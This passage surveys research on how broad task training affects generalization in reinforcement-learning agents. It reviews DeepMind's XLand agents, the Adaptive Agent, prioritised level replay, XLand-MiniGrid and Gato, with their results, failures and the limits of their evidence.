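### Scoring games that cannot be compared

A raw average over XLand tasks would be a poor measure of skill, because one game may allow 800 points and another only 20, and a good average can include total failure on a tenth of the games. The researchers therefore estimated the best obtainable score for each game from the best mixture of agents they had already trained, playing against the least favourable co-players. They divided an agent's score by that estimate to get its normalised score.

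They then sorted the normalised scores from worst to best. A score of 82% at the 10th percentile means the agent reached at least 82% of the reference score on about nine games in ten. The 50th percentile is the median. Participation, a separate measure, is the share of tasks in which the agent earned any reward, even for a single step out of 900.

The reference score comes from other trained agents, so 100% is not perfect play and a new agent can exceed it. The paper gives no human scores for comparison.

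### Results on held-out tasks

The main test set had 11,746 tasks, made by pairing each of 1,678 combinations of world and game with each of seven co-players. The researchers removed from training any world that matched a test world, and any game that matched a test game or differed from one only in the colours of its objects.

| Best agent after | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
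| Generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The team examined the test tasks in which the final agent never earned a reward and judged them all impossible even for a person. Nearly all required the agent to put an opponent on a particular floor or make the opponent hold something, and in one a physics bug had put the object out of reach. The agent earned some reward in every other test task. A single rewarded step, lasting about an eighth of a second, is enough to meet that standard, so the percentile scores are better evidence of skill.

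Every test game was also a new combination of familiar predicates, produced by much the same generator as the training games. The team's 42 hand-designed tasks differed more from the training games, and the generator would almost never have produced many of them. The agent earned reward in 36. In Capture the Flag, each player has to carry the opponent's cube back to its own base while its own cube is also there. The final agent usually managed the return trip, while the previous generation's agent often got lost on the way. In another task, a ball starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the ball isn't touching the bottom and the agent isn't holding it. The earlier agent kept lifting the ball and dropping it, which earned reward while it fell. The final agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked its way down, often pinning it against a wall.

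Hide and seek, which was not in the training set, provides some of the clearest evidence that skill transferred to new games. The team saved 13 copies of the agent at different points in the last generation of training and made them play each other. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking, although the copies had never trained against one another. They had encountered the goal of seeing another player during training, but against opponents with other goals.

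The agent also seemed able to tell when it had succeeded. In one task it had to put a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping those two apart, which requires a row with the purple cube in the middle. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute, reached a correct arrangement and stopped, although it could not see its reward. By clustering the states of the agent's network, the researchers could tell with at least 80% accuracy whether it was earning a reward. An agent that can recognize success can use the same method for any goal in the language, rearranging objects until the goal is met.

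The researchers switched the agent to a different one-predicate goal in the middle of an episode, which never happened in training. The agent scored almost as well as one that had the second goal from the start.

### Thirty minutes of practice

The team also fine-tuned the final agent on a selection of the hand-designed tasks, for 100 million steps on each (about 30 minutes of computing, or about five months of play). This raised its average score from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum, which is a loose upper bound because even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects. An agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps averaged 9% and earned no points on most of the tasks.

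Stooke and colleagues also report an average improvement of 340%, which looks inconsistent with a rise from 39% to 77%, less than a doubling. They probably averaged the percentage gains on each task. Suppose an agent goes from 10 to 80 on one task and from 70 to 75 on another. Its average score rises from 40 to 77.5, but its gains of 700% and 7% average more than 350%. A few tasks with very low starting scores can account for most of such an average, so the change from 39% to 77% is the better guide.

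The comparison with the from-scratch agent shows that training in XLand was very useful for learning new XLand tasks, but it does not show why. The experienced agent already had 2,000 times as much practice at steering, recognising objects and reading goals, and might have learned much of this from a far smaller set of games.

### How much the variety contributed

The researchers removed parts of their method one at a time to see how much each mattered. In training runs of 20 billion steps, removing only the task filter lowered the score at the 10th percentile by about 65%. Replacing population-based training with a simple set of eight agents lowered that score by about 20%, and also replacing the specialised network lowered it by about another 30%.

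The agents without a filter drew their tasks from the same enormous space as the others but did far worse, so breadth alone was not enough, at least in that amount of training. Their runs were a tenth as long as the final generation's, and they might have caught up later, though the early generations make this doubtful. Agents trained from scratch with both the filter and self reward-play removed learned nothing useful, while the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps.

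A defender of the vast task space can reply that the filter needs a large and varied space to choose from, because agents need easy tasks at first and harder ones as they improve. Procgen agents got a similar benefit from easy mazes. On this view, breadth is necessary but has to come with a curriculum, which is roughly what the team concluded.

The experiments do not show that the agent needed as many as 700,000 games, because Stooke and colleagues report no comparison with a narrower task space. They could have trained the same agent for the same number of steps on 700, 7,000 and 70,000 games, much as Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels in CoinRun. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 700,000 games were far more than the agent needed or too few.

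Fewer tasks may have been enough. All the goals combine four relations and sixteen things with "and", "or" and "not". An agent that has learned to check each predicate and combine the results can interpret almost any new goal, much as someone with a small vocabulary can understand sentences they have never heard. The network was also designed to handle goals built this way. It estimates the reward from pursuing each of a goal's options separately, and focuses on one if that looks better than its current plan. So part of the agent's ability to handle new goals came from its design, although it still had to learn what the predicates look like and how to make them true.

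Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner's *Proposal*, prompted by XLand, suggests experiments on how an agent's ability to generalize changes with the complexity of its problems. DeepMind's successor to the project, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), added changeable rules to XLand and compared training pools of different sizes.

### Where the agent failed

The agent never earned a reward in six of the hand-designed tasks. Some of these failures match gaps in its training. In one task, the agent had to build a bridge out of objects to reach another object across a chasm. It walked into the chasm and stayed there. The generator never produced a place that players could not climb out of, so training gave the agent no reason to avoid one.

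The agent did sometimes build structures. In a world without ramps, which also never occurred in training, it threw objects around until a slab landed against a ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind described "glimpses of tool use" and noted that such behaviour often looked accidental. The agent also earned reward when the gap was narrower. But it failed whenever a task needed several ramps in a row, and according to the paper's list of hand-designed tasks, it earned no reward in one that required using objects to climb to a higher floor.

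Three more of the failed tasks required the agent to influence another player. In the simplest, the co-player follows the agent, so the agent only has to walk to the right floor. The agent could not see the co-player's goal, so it needed to experiment to learn how the co-player would react, and it did not. These failures also affect how to interpret the perfect record on the main test set, because most of the tasks that the team excluded as impossible required the agent to move or control another player. The exclusions therefore removed much of the evidence about a kind of task that the agent could not do even when it was possible.

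Further training fixed at least one of these failures. After 30 minutes of practice on the simplest following task, the agent reliably led the co-player to its floor, so its network could learn the skill and had lacked only the relevant experience. This fits the claim that agents need the right variety, but it also shows that 3.4 million tasks had left out something a person would find easy.

The remaining failure has no such obvious explanation. The agent had to reach a cube that it could see from the start but could not walk to directly. It never did, although it succeeded in a similar task with a floor as the target.

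### Reception and later use

The results impressed many people who follow AI. In an explanation of the training method excerpted in *What I Read* (2021), the blogger 1a3orn wrote that the agents had an "entirely unprecedented level of generality" for reinforcement learning. In *DeepMind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo compared them to GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, which was fairly weak. Kokotajlo expected an equivalent of GPT-3, the far more capable model that followed GPT-1 two years later, to come after two more papers and with much more computing power.

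That forecast assumed that the agents' skills would keep broadening as the agents and their environments grew, but the 2021 experiments gave this assumption only limited support. Every test, including the fine-tuning, took place inside XLand, with the same physics, controls and goal language. Even an agent that can handle any combination of the 212 predicates can't be told to "put all the pyramids together", because the goal language has no word for "all". DeepMind's post described the agents as "starting to be generally capable within this task space", a much narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

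Researchers have since adopted XLand's way of defining tasks. XLand-MiniGrid, a benchmark in a simple grid world, generates tasks from goals, rules and starting positions. *ARM-FM* (2025), which uses large pretrained models to design rewards, evaluates its method on 1,000 of these tasks to see how well the agent adapts to new ones.

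## The same view for agents that learn during a task: AdA

The XLand agent of 2021 met each new task with the skills it already had, and it failed when it needed to experiment, for instance to find out how another player would react. DeepMind designed its next agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), to do better at this. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* argues that an agent will always fail some tasks on its first attempt, but can still master them if it learns quickly from feedback. DeepMind therefore expected training on a vast range of tasks to make an agent good at in-context adaptation, so that it could learn a new task in a few attempts. It also compared training on a smaller and a larger pool of tasks, which the 2021 work had not done.

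### Rules that the agent has to discover

AdA trained in XLand 2.0, which keeps the 3D arenas of the original and adds production rules. A production rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it vanish and the new ones appear. Each task can have its own set of rules. The agent can see all of them, or some can be hidden, either entirely or in part, such as one of the objects or the relation between them.

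In Wrong Pair Disappears, one of the hand-designed test tasks, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the arena contains no black cube. One of two hidden rules creates the cube, and the other destroys the objects needed to make it. Suppose the first rule turns a yellow pyramid and a purple sphere into the cube when they come close together, and the second makes the pyramid vanish if it comes near a black sphere. An agent that carries the pyramid to the black sphere can no longer succeed in that attempt, and it could not have known this from what it saw beforehand. After the arena resets, an agent that remembers the failure can bring the pyramid to the purple sphere instead, pick up the cube and earn reward while holding it. On its third attempt, it can go straight to the right objects.

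The generator builds single-player tasks in a similar way. It picks a simple goal, then adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to produce the objects in the goal. It also scatters up to ten distracting objects, hides a random part of the rules, and adds dead-end rules that can use up something the agent needs. These dead ends penalise an agent that triggers every rule it can. More than 10<sup>40</sup> tasks are possible, but the researchers sampled a fixed pool before training.

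### Several attempts with one memory

The researchers call each attempt at a task a trial and a series of trials at the same task an episode. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps. The task then resets to its starting state, except that the agent may face a different way. In training, an episode had one to six trials. The agent's memory carried over between trials within an episode and was cleared before the next episode.

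RL², the method that Packer and colleagues found difficult to train, works on the same principle. AdA's network also receives the goal, any visible rules and the time left. Unlike the original XLand agent, AdA can see its reward and use it to tell which experiments worked. Its memory is a Transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, and covers about 1,800 steps, enough for six trials of the maximum length. Nobody programmed the agent to experiment, but training counts the rewards from the whole episode, so it reinforces early experiments that lead to higher rewards in later trials.

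A broad pool of tasks could teach an agent to learn only if its network was able to remember its experiments. A plain recurrent network, which has to compress everything it has seen into one set of numbers, could not adapt to XLand 2.0 tasks, even though it had the same total size as the Transformer and trained on the same pool. Letting the recurrent network look back at stored moments from its past recovered most of the Transformer's performance.

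### Prioritised level replay

Like the original XLand agent's training, AdA's had to avoid tasks that were too easy or too hard. The main runs used a version of prioritised level replay, a curriculum that Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced in *Prioritized Level Replay*.

Ideally, an agent would practise the tasks on which it has the most regret, meaning the largest difference between the best possible score and its own. Nobody knows the best possible score on a newly generated task, so the method estimates regret from the agent's prediction errors. As the agent plays, its network predicts how much reward is still to come. The error at step t is

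$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where V(s<sub>t</sub>) is the prediction at that step, r<sub>t</sub> is the reward that follows, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the agent expects 2 more points, then earns 1 and now expects 4 more. Treating γ as 1, the error is 3. Errors are small on tasks the agent has mastered. They are also small on tasks far beyond it, where it correctly expects to earn nothing. They are largest on tasks that it has only begun to solve.

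In AdA's version, a program repeats the following steps:

1. It keeps an archive of up to 1,000 tasks, each with a regret estimate based on the average size of the agent's errors.
2. One time in five, it picks a task from the archive and trains the agent on it. It favours tasks with high estimates and tasks that the agent has not played recently, whose estimates may be out of date.
3. The rest of the time, it picks a new task from the pool, and the agent plays it without training on it.
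4. If the new task's estimate is higher than the lowest in the archive, the new task replaces that one.

The estimate uses only the last trial of an episode, where large errors suggest that the agent has not yet learned the task. Errors in earlier trials may be large only because the agent is still exploring.

Jiang and colleagues first tested the idea on Procgen, with 200 easy training levels per game and 25 million steps. Changing only how often agents practised each level raised their scores on held-out levels to 128% of the scores with uniform sampling, averaged over the sixteen games. The improvement was statistically significant in ten games, and the score in Maze stayed at 5.5. BigFish, where the score rose from 3.7 to 10.9, accounted for much of the average gain, which would have been about 17% without it.

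The same researchers also tested agents in a family of grid mazes with about 4 billion possible levels. Agents that used prioritised level replay on only 6,000 of these levels did better on new mazes than agents that sampled evenly from all 4 billion. The agents with the full set had time to play only a small fraction of it, and each method had only three training runs. Even so, choosing levels well clearly helped more here than having a far larger supply.

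### Improvement on held-out tasks

The main single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play, on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, including a week to train a smaller teacher network. The agent was still improving at the end.

The researchers tested it on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with arenas and combinations of goals and rules that had not appeared in training. They divided AdA's reward in the last attempt by the best reward of a copy that they had fine-tuned on the test tasks. A score of 1 therefore means doing as well as that copy. The conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* gives these results:

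| Measure | One attempt | After 13 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score at the 20th percentile | 0.04 | 0.61 |

AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks. The rise at the 20th percentile means that AdA went from almost no reward to a fairly good score on many of the tasks it had found hardest. The researchers also trained an agent in the same way but with only one attempt per episode. This agent did no better than AdA did on its first attempts, so learning to adapt had not made AdA's first attempts worse.

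AdA's exploration had limits. It scored the same on its first attempt whether it had one attempt or eight, although an ideal learner might sometimes give up early reward to gather information for later attempts. The researchers suggested that counting reward from every attempt may have discouraged this. Agents trained on up to six attempts also stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Agents trained on up to 24 attempts, with a longer memory, kept adapting in episodes that lasted more than half an hour.

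### The comparison with people

The claim about human timescales comes from comparing AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the physics. They cannot clear their memories between episodes as AdA does, so each person played each test task with only one limit, which was one, two, three, five or eight attempts, and the order of the tasks differed for each person. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and limit.

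Both AdA and the players did better with more attempts. On most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the players, especially over the first few attempts. The main graph divides all scores by the reward of a copy of AdA fine-tuned on these tasks. But the players had reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers added a second graph that divides each group's scores by that group's own maximum. If people improve from 0.3 to 0.6 and AdA from 0.4 to 0.8, for example, both curves go from 0.5 to 1 on the second graph. That graph can therefore show that AdA and people improve over a similar number of attempts, but not that they play equally well.

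The results for individual tasks were more varied. People could solve Spacer Tool, in which the player must bring two objects together without touching either, by pushing with a third object, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so this is another skill that AdA had little chance to learn despite the vast pool of tasks. AdA could solve one version of Small Workstation that people could not, probably because that version requires very precise handling of objects on a high plateau.

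The comparison to human timescales also covers only learning during the test. Before the test, AdA had already played for centuries in XLand, while the human players had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of experience outside XLand.

### 200 million tasks against 25 billion

To test the effect of breadth directly, the researchers trained agents on two pools of tasks, one 125 times the size of the other. Each task again combined a world with a game, which now included production rules as well as a goal. On each pool, they trained one agent with 23 million Transformer parameters and one with 75 million. All four agents trained for 25 billion steps with a task filter much like the one in the original XLand.

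With both network sizes, the agent trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks. The advantage was most noticeable at the 20th percentile and was greater for the larger network. The researchers concluded that larger networks are especially likely to overfit a small pool. They plotted the scores but did not give the size of the advantage in numbers.

It may seem odd that 200 million tasks could be too few. In fact, no agent had time to play anything like that many. Each task that passed the filter ran for 30 episodes. If trials averaged 25 seconds and episodes averaged 3.5 trials, each task took about 20,000 steps, so an agent could train on only about 1.3 million tasks. Even if every task had been as short as possible, the total would have been about 11 million. The two pools therefore gave an agent about the same number of different tasks, but the smaller pool repeated the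 same worlds and games much more often:

| | Smaller pool | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Possible tasks | 200 million | 25 billion |
| Tasks per world in training (estimate) | 320 | 25 |
| Tasks per game in training (estimate) | 25 | 2.5 |

The figure of 25 billion therefore exaggerates the variety that any agent experienced. The experiment compared 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games with 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Because both numbers rose together, it cannot separate the effect of new terrain from that of new goals and rules.

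Even with that qualification, this is stronger evidence that breadth helps than anything in the 2021 work, because training time, network size and curriculum were the same for both pools. It has three main weaknesses. First, two pool sizes are too few to show how quickly the benefit of adding tasks shrinks as the pool grows.

Second, the researchers trained only one agent for each combination of pool and network. They had trained five copies of a similar agent from different random starting weights, and the standard deviation of the scores was at most 0.04 at the median and 0.02 at the 20th percentile. They reported that the differences in their experiments were clearly larger than this. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain those differences, though repeated runs with each pool would have been a better check.

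Third, every agent spent its first 4 billion steps partly copying the same teacher, which had trained on the smaller pool. Even the agents with the larger pool therefore got some of their skill from the smaller one. This may have made the two groups more alike and hidden some of the benefit of breadth, but testing that would require a run with no teacher or with a teacher trained on the larger pool.

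### Terrain, curricula, networks and memory

A further experiment showed that the number of tasks can be a misleading measure of variety. The researchers compared the pool of 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games with one that had the same number of games but only a single empty room. To make up for the missing worlds, they gave the room 5,000 starting arrangements of objects, so this pool had more tasks, 250 million instead of 200 million. Performance in the empty room improved as networks grew to 42 million Transformer parameters and then got worse, while performance with varied terrain kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size tested.

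This suggests that large networks need complex tasks as well as many of them, but the comparison had two weaknesses. The researchers tested each group on its own kind of terrain. The groups also had different teachers, and the teacher for the empty-room group came from a line of more than six generations of agents that began in the original XLand. The researchers acknowledged they could not separate the effect of the teachers from that of the terrain.

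As with the original XLand agent, a vast pool of tasks was much less useful without a good way of choosing from it. Agents trained on uniformly sampled tasks did much worse than agents trained with either the filter or prioritised level replay, both on first attempts and after many. Prioritised level replay did better than the filter, mainly when agents had many attempts. Under both methods, training moved from simpler tasks to ones with more rules, although neither method measures difficulty directly.

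Larger networks also helped, especially with adaptation. As the Transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, the median score rose from about 0.49 to about 0.65 on the first attempt, and from about 0.77 to about 0.95 after 13 attempts. The larger network therefore closed roughly a third of the gap to a perfect score on first attempts, but nearly four-fifths of it after 13. These agents all trained for the same number of steps, which takes far more computation with a large network. Among agents trained with equal total computation, the one with 57 million Transformer parameters did best, though the researchers suspected that inefficient software had put the largest networks at a disadvantage.

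The largest network did better than a network with less than a tenth as many Transformer parameters when it was trained with a teacher, but worse when it wasn't. Extending the memory from 600 to 4,200 steps also raised scores, even in tests short enough to fit in a smaller memory. These results make it hard to say how much breadth AdA's skill requires, since the benefit of a broad pool depended on the curriculum, the network and the teacher.

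### Independent tests in a simpler XLand

DeepMind did not release XLand, and few other groups could afford to train on 64 chips for five weeks. In response, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built *XLand-MiniGrid*, a free grid-world version that can run millions of steps per second. Its tasks also use hidden production rules, with up to eighteen per task, and it comes with sets of up to three million combinations of goals and rules.

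Their test agent used RL² and was similar to AdA but much simpler. On the most varied set of tasks, it was well short of the best possible performance after one trillion steps, ten times as many as in AdA's main run. The researchers also removed some types of goal from training, left the types of rule unchanged, and tested the agent on the removed goals. It scored far lower on these, even on the simplest set of tasks, which has no production rules.

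This is a harder test than AdA's, whose held-out tasks combined familiar kinds of goals and rules in new ways. It suggests that a million tasks may not prepare an agent for a kind of goal that none of them contains. However, the agent lacked AdA's Transformer and had trouble even with familiar kinds of goals. The experiment therefore shows only that a million tasks are not enough for a simple learner, and a stronger one might have done better with the same tasks.

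In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) used this environment to study agents that learn from recordings instead of their own play. They recorded ordinary agents as they learned 28,876 tasks, which produced about 100 billion steps of data and took 50,000 GPU hours. They then trained Transformers on these recordings using two existing methods. Algorithm Distillation trains a network to predict a learning agent's next action from its history, in the hope that the network will learn the process of improvement itself. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer trains a network to predict the best action from a sample of experience in the same task.

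The researchers tested Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on 1,024 new tasks, with 500 attempts at each. After training on a simpler set of 10,000 tasks, Algorithm Distillation improved its score from about 0.28 to 0.4. With the full dataset, it improved faster but reached a similar level. The agents in the recordings had finished with average scores of about 0.9. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer failed to adapt even in the simplest tasks, which the researchers attributed to its difficulty with environments the agent can only partly see.

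Training on nearly 30,000 tasks therefore produced some in-context adaptation, but not much. More tasks might not have solved the problem, because Algorithm Distillation had not fully learned the data it already had: it also did badly on training tasks with many rules.

### Newer results on the number of tasks

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the idea that agents and networks need many tasks to adapt to new ones, though under conditions that differ from AdA's. *Vintix* (2025) trained a model for in-context reinforcement learning on 87 tasks, including robot-arm and robot-hand tasks. The model improved on some tasks through trial and error, but it could not yet handle significantly new ones. It did no better than random actions on the Bin-Picking task and worse than random on Hand-Kettle. *Vintix* notes that earlier work had used far more tasks even in toy problems. This fits AdA's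 results, but *Vintix* did not test whether the same model would improve if trained on more tasks.

In a more systematic experiment outside reinforcement learning, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks and varied how similar the tasks were. Models trained on too few tasks did badly on new ones. Models trained on many similar tasks could handle new tasks of the same kind but failed on different kinds. Only models trained on many varied tasks succeeded at both. The same distinction could explain why AdA did well on new combinations of familiar parts but could not solve Spacer Tool, although the models in that study did not have to explore or earn rewards.

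The benefit of more tasks can also depend on the agent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained several agents on different numbers of tasks, with 20 runs for each condition. A planning agent called Skipper and a standard baseline generalized better as the number of tasks grew. Two other planning agents, LEAP and Director, performed about the same as they had with 50 tasks.

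Too much variety may be a disadvantage if an agent has to keep learning. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid world in which agents combine objects according to hidden recipes, much as in XLand 2.0. The agents kept updating their weights as the researchers moved them from one set of tasks to another. After a single move, agents that had trained on more varied tasks lost less of their performance. Over ten sets, a little variety still helped, but with a lot of it, success on new tasks stopped rising, while performance on old tasks kept improving even without practice. AdA's tests could not have revealed this problem, because its weights stayed fixed once training ended.

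## The view that training one network across many domains produces general skill: Gato

The XLand agents trained on millions of tasks, all in one simulator with one set of controls. By contrast, Gato, a single network that DeepMind presented in May 2022, played Atari games, moved simulated bodies, stacked blocks with a real robot arm, captioned images and held simple conversations.

### The case for one network

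Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, proposed that one network could learn to do a large number of tasks and could then learn many more from a little extra data. A network that accepts any data a program can turn into a sequence has much more to learn from than one built for a single domain, and researchers don't have to design a new network for each domain. Language models had kept improving as they grew, and general methods that made good use of computing power had tended to overtake specialised ones. Reed and colleagues therefore expected that scaling up this approach would lead to "a useful general-purpose agent".

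This proposal combines two claims. The first is that researchers can keep adding training data "towards covering any task, behavior and embodiment of interest", where an embodiment is the body the agent controls. An agent trained that way might never need to generalize very far, but somebody would have to supply data for every kind of task. The second is that practice in one domain makes an agent learn faster in another. Only this transfer between domains would reduce the number of environments people have to build.

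### Turning play into a sequence of tokens

Gato is a Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. Like a language model, it reads a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, so a program first has to convert everything the agent sees and does into tokens:

- Text becomes word fragments, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Images become squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network turns each square into a list of numbers that the Transformer can read.
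- Button presses become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous quantities, such as joint angles and motor commands, go onto a scale from −1 to 1. The program divides the scale into 1,024 equal bins and numbers them from 32,000 to 33,023.

For example, a motor command of 0.3 falls into bin 665, counting from 0, and becomes token 32,665.

Each step of play consists of the observation's tokens, a separator and the action's tokens. To play, Gato reads the observation and predicts the action one token at a time. The program converts those tokens back into a button press or a set of motor commands, the environment returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

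Nothing in the sequence identifies the task, and several tasks may look alike. In their tests, Reed and colleagues therefore first gave Gato part of a successful demonstration to continue. Gato can process only 1,024 tokens at once, and one image can take up more than a hundred, so in some environments its input covers only a few moments of play.

### Learning by imitation

Gato learned to predict the text and recorded actions in its training data, without acting in the environments or learning from rewards. Most of the recordings came from specialist agents that had already learned the tasks through reinforcement learning. For each Atari game, the researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps and recorded about 20,000 of its episodes. They found it worked well to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert's best sustained performance.

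Gato's scores on these tasks are therefore evidence that one network can hold hundreds of skills, but not that broad training can discover them, because the specialists had already done the exploring. Every task also needed an environment and a competent player to record before Gato could learn from it, so the method still requires building environments. Reed and colleagues chose imitation for simplicity and expected reinforcement learning to work in principle too, but they did not test this with Gato.

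Imitation is less of a problem for the claim about learning new tasks faster, because researchers can still measure whether earlier training in other domains reduces the number of demonstrations a network needs for a new task.

### Scores on the training tasks

On a scale where random play is 0% and the specialist is 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks. (The 604 appear to include eight collections of text and images, since the paper lists only 596 control tasks.) The task counts overstate how varied the training was, because 254 of the control tasks are levels of DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D simulator, and 110 are versions of tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies and mechanisms.

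Average scores varied widely between domains:

| Domain | Training tasks | Average score relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, following instructions in a grid world | 46 | 93.2% |
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World, tasks for a simulated robot arm | 45 | 87.0% |
| Control Suite, with direct readings of joints | 30 | 63.6% |
| Procgen | 16 | 60.8% |
| Atari | 51 | 30.9% |
| Control Suite, with images only | 28 | 26.3% |

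The experts in Atari were often far better than people, so 30.9% is better than it looks. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of the games. But a network of the same size and design, trained only on Atari, did so in 44. In the other seven games, the experts that supplied its data were also below human level.

Adding other domains apparently made the network worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they took the result as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. They may be right, but the cause could also be too little training on Atari, since these 51 games supplied less than a tenth of Gato's training data.

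The researchers also compared networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same amount of training, the larger networks scored higher on the training tasks. This shows that a larger network can hold more skills, but not whether it learns new ones more easily. Not every domain needed a large network or training on other domains. A network with 79 million parameters, trained only on Meta-World, succeeded in 96.6% of its attempts across all 50 tasks in that suite.

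### Four held-out tasks

Ideally, Gato would learn a new task just from seeing a demonstration. In early tests in new environments, demonstrations made no significant difference, which Reed and colleagues attributed to the network's short memory. They fine-tuned the network instead.

To save computing power, they used the version with 364 million parameters. They removed all data for four tasks from the training set: swinging up a pole on a cart (Control Suite), an assembly task for a robot arm (Meta-World), collecting green apples before gold ones (DeepMind Lab) and the Atari game Boxing. For each task, they compared four starting points:

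- a network trained on all the remaining data
- a network trained only on other tasks from the same domain
- a network trained only on text and images, with no control tasks
- a network with random weights

They fine-tuned each network on between 1 and 1,000 expert episodes of the held-out task, and repeated this with three different selections of episodes. The final score was the highest point on a smoothed curve of performance during fine-tuning.

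The network trained on everything may beat the one with random weights only because it was trained on similar tasks. It also has to beat the network trained only on the same domain to show that the other domains helped.

| Held-out task | All data compared with same domain only | Text and images only compared with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | All data better | No benefit |
| Assembly | All data slightly but consistently better | Worse |
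| Apples in order | No visible difference | Better |
| Boxing | Neither beat random weights | Worse |

The paper's best evidence for transfer between domains comes from the pole and assembly tasks. In the apple task, training on DeepMind Lab alone brought the network close to the maximum score, so training on other domains could raise the score only slightly. In Boxing, the network with random weights seemed to do better than all the others, including the one trained on other Atari games.

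Reed and colleagues suggested that the difference depends on images, which the pole and assembly tasks do not use. DeepMind Lab's scenes look fairly natural, so practice at captioning photographs might help there, while Boxing looks unlike almost everything else in the training data. The explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the results, and many other patterns could fit just four tasks.

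Four tasks are very few for a claim about general skill. The researchers trained only one network on each mixture of data. They repeated the fine-tuning with three selections of episodes, but not the original training, so the small advantage in the assembly task could be partly luck in that training. All four tasks were new but came from domains that Gato had trained on, so the experiment cannot show whether Gato would learn an unfamiliar domain quickly.

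Some of the "other domains" were fairly similar to the held-out tasks. The full training set included dozens of other simulated bodies and further versions of the Control Suite, and a network learning to balance a pole may have benefited mainly from those. The results for the text-and-image network are consistent with this, since its training did not help it balance the pole and made it worse at assembly.

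### Stacking blocks

Gato's largest advantage over training from scratch came in robot experiments. In Gato's training data, the robot always stacked a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues collected 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, with block shapes that were not in that data, and fine-tuned the full-size Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations of the new task. Gato then succeeded in 60% of its attempts on the real robot. A network trained from scratch succeeded in one of 200 attempts (0.5%). This network usually moved the robot towards the blue block and sometimes placed it on the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

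This shows that earlier training can make a robot skill much easier to learn, but it doesn't show that training on Atari games or captions helped. Gato had already learned from about 387,000 successful stacks in simulation and 15,000 on real robots. The researchers would have needed a network trained on those stacks alone to isolate the effect of the other domains.

They did make that comparison in simulation, with the 364-million-parameter network and the original red-on-blue task, using block shapes it had not trained on. The network trained only on stacking did best overall. Even one trained only on the Control Suite beat the network trained on everything, both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on many episodes. Reed and colleagues concluded that Gato, at its current size, might be trading some efficiency at learning new tasks for generality.

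### Objections to the approach

Before Gato, a 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues warned that data from robots are scarce and do not cover enough bodies, tasks and environments. Reed and colleagues quoted this warning and replied that the scarcity is why researchers need a generalist agent, since it could adapt to a new robot with little data. Their reply assumes that experience transfers well between domains, but their own experiments gave only mixed support for that.

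Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), who were building a similar agent at Google at the same time, noted in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* that Gato learned only from nearly optimal play and needed an expert demonstration to start it off. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) later objected more broadly in *Vintix II* that agents of this kind generally do not use rewards to correct themselves while they act. Gato can continue an expert's behaviour, but its training has not taught it to try something else if that behaviour fails in a new task.

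### Learning from other Atari games

Lee and colleagues used one domain, Atari, and recordings of both good and bad play. Their data came from DQN agents at every stage of learning, across 41 games. Simply imitating such data would reproduce a lot of bad play, so their network also predicts the return, meaning the total reward still to come, and chooses its action to match. When it plays, the program shifts these predictions towards high returns:

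$$\log P(R \mid \text{expert}) = \log P(R) + \kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}} + \text{constant}$$

Here P(R) is the network's estimate of the probability of a return R, returns run from −20 to 100, and κ is 10. A return of 80 therefore gets e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, times as much extra weight as a return of 20. The network selects 80 as its target unless it assigns that return a very low probability, and then picks an action that would usually lead to the target.

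The 200-million-parameter network averaged 126% of human performance on its training games, excluding the top and bottom quarters of scores. The recorded play it learned from averaged 101% by the same measure. So a network can outperform the recordings it learns from, although agents trained on a single game still did best.

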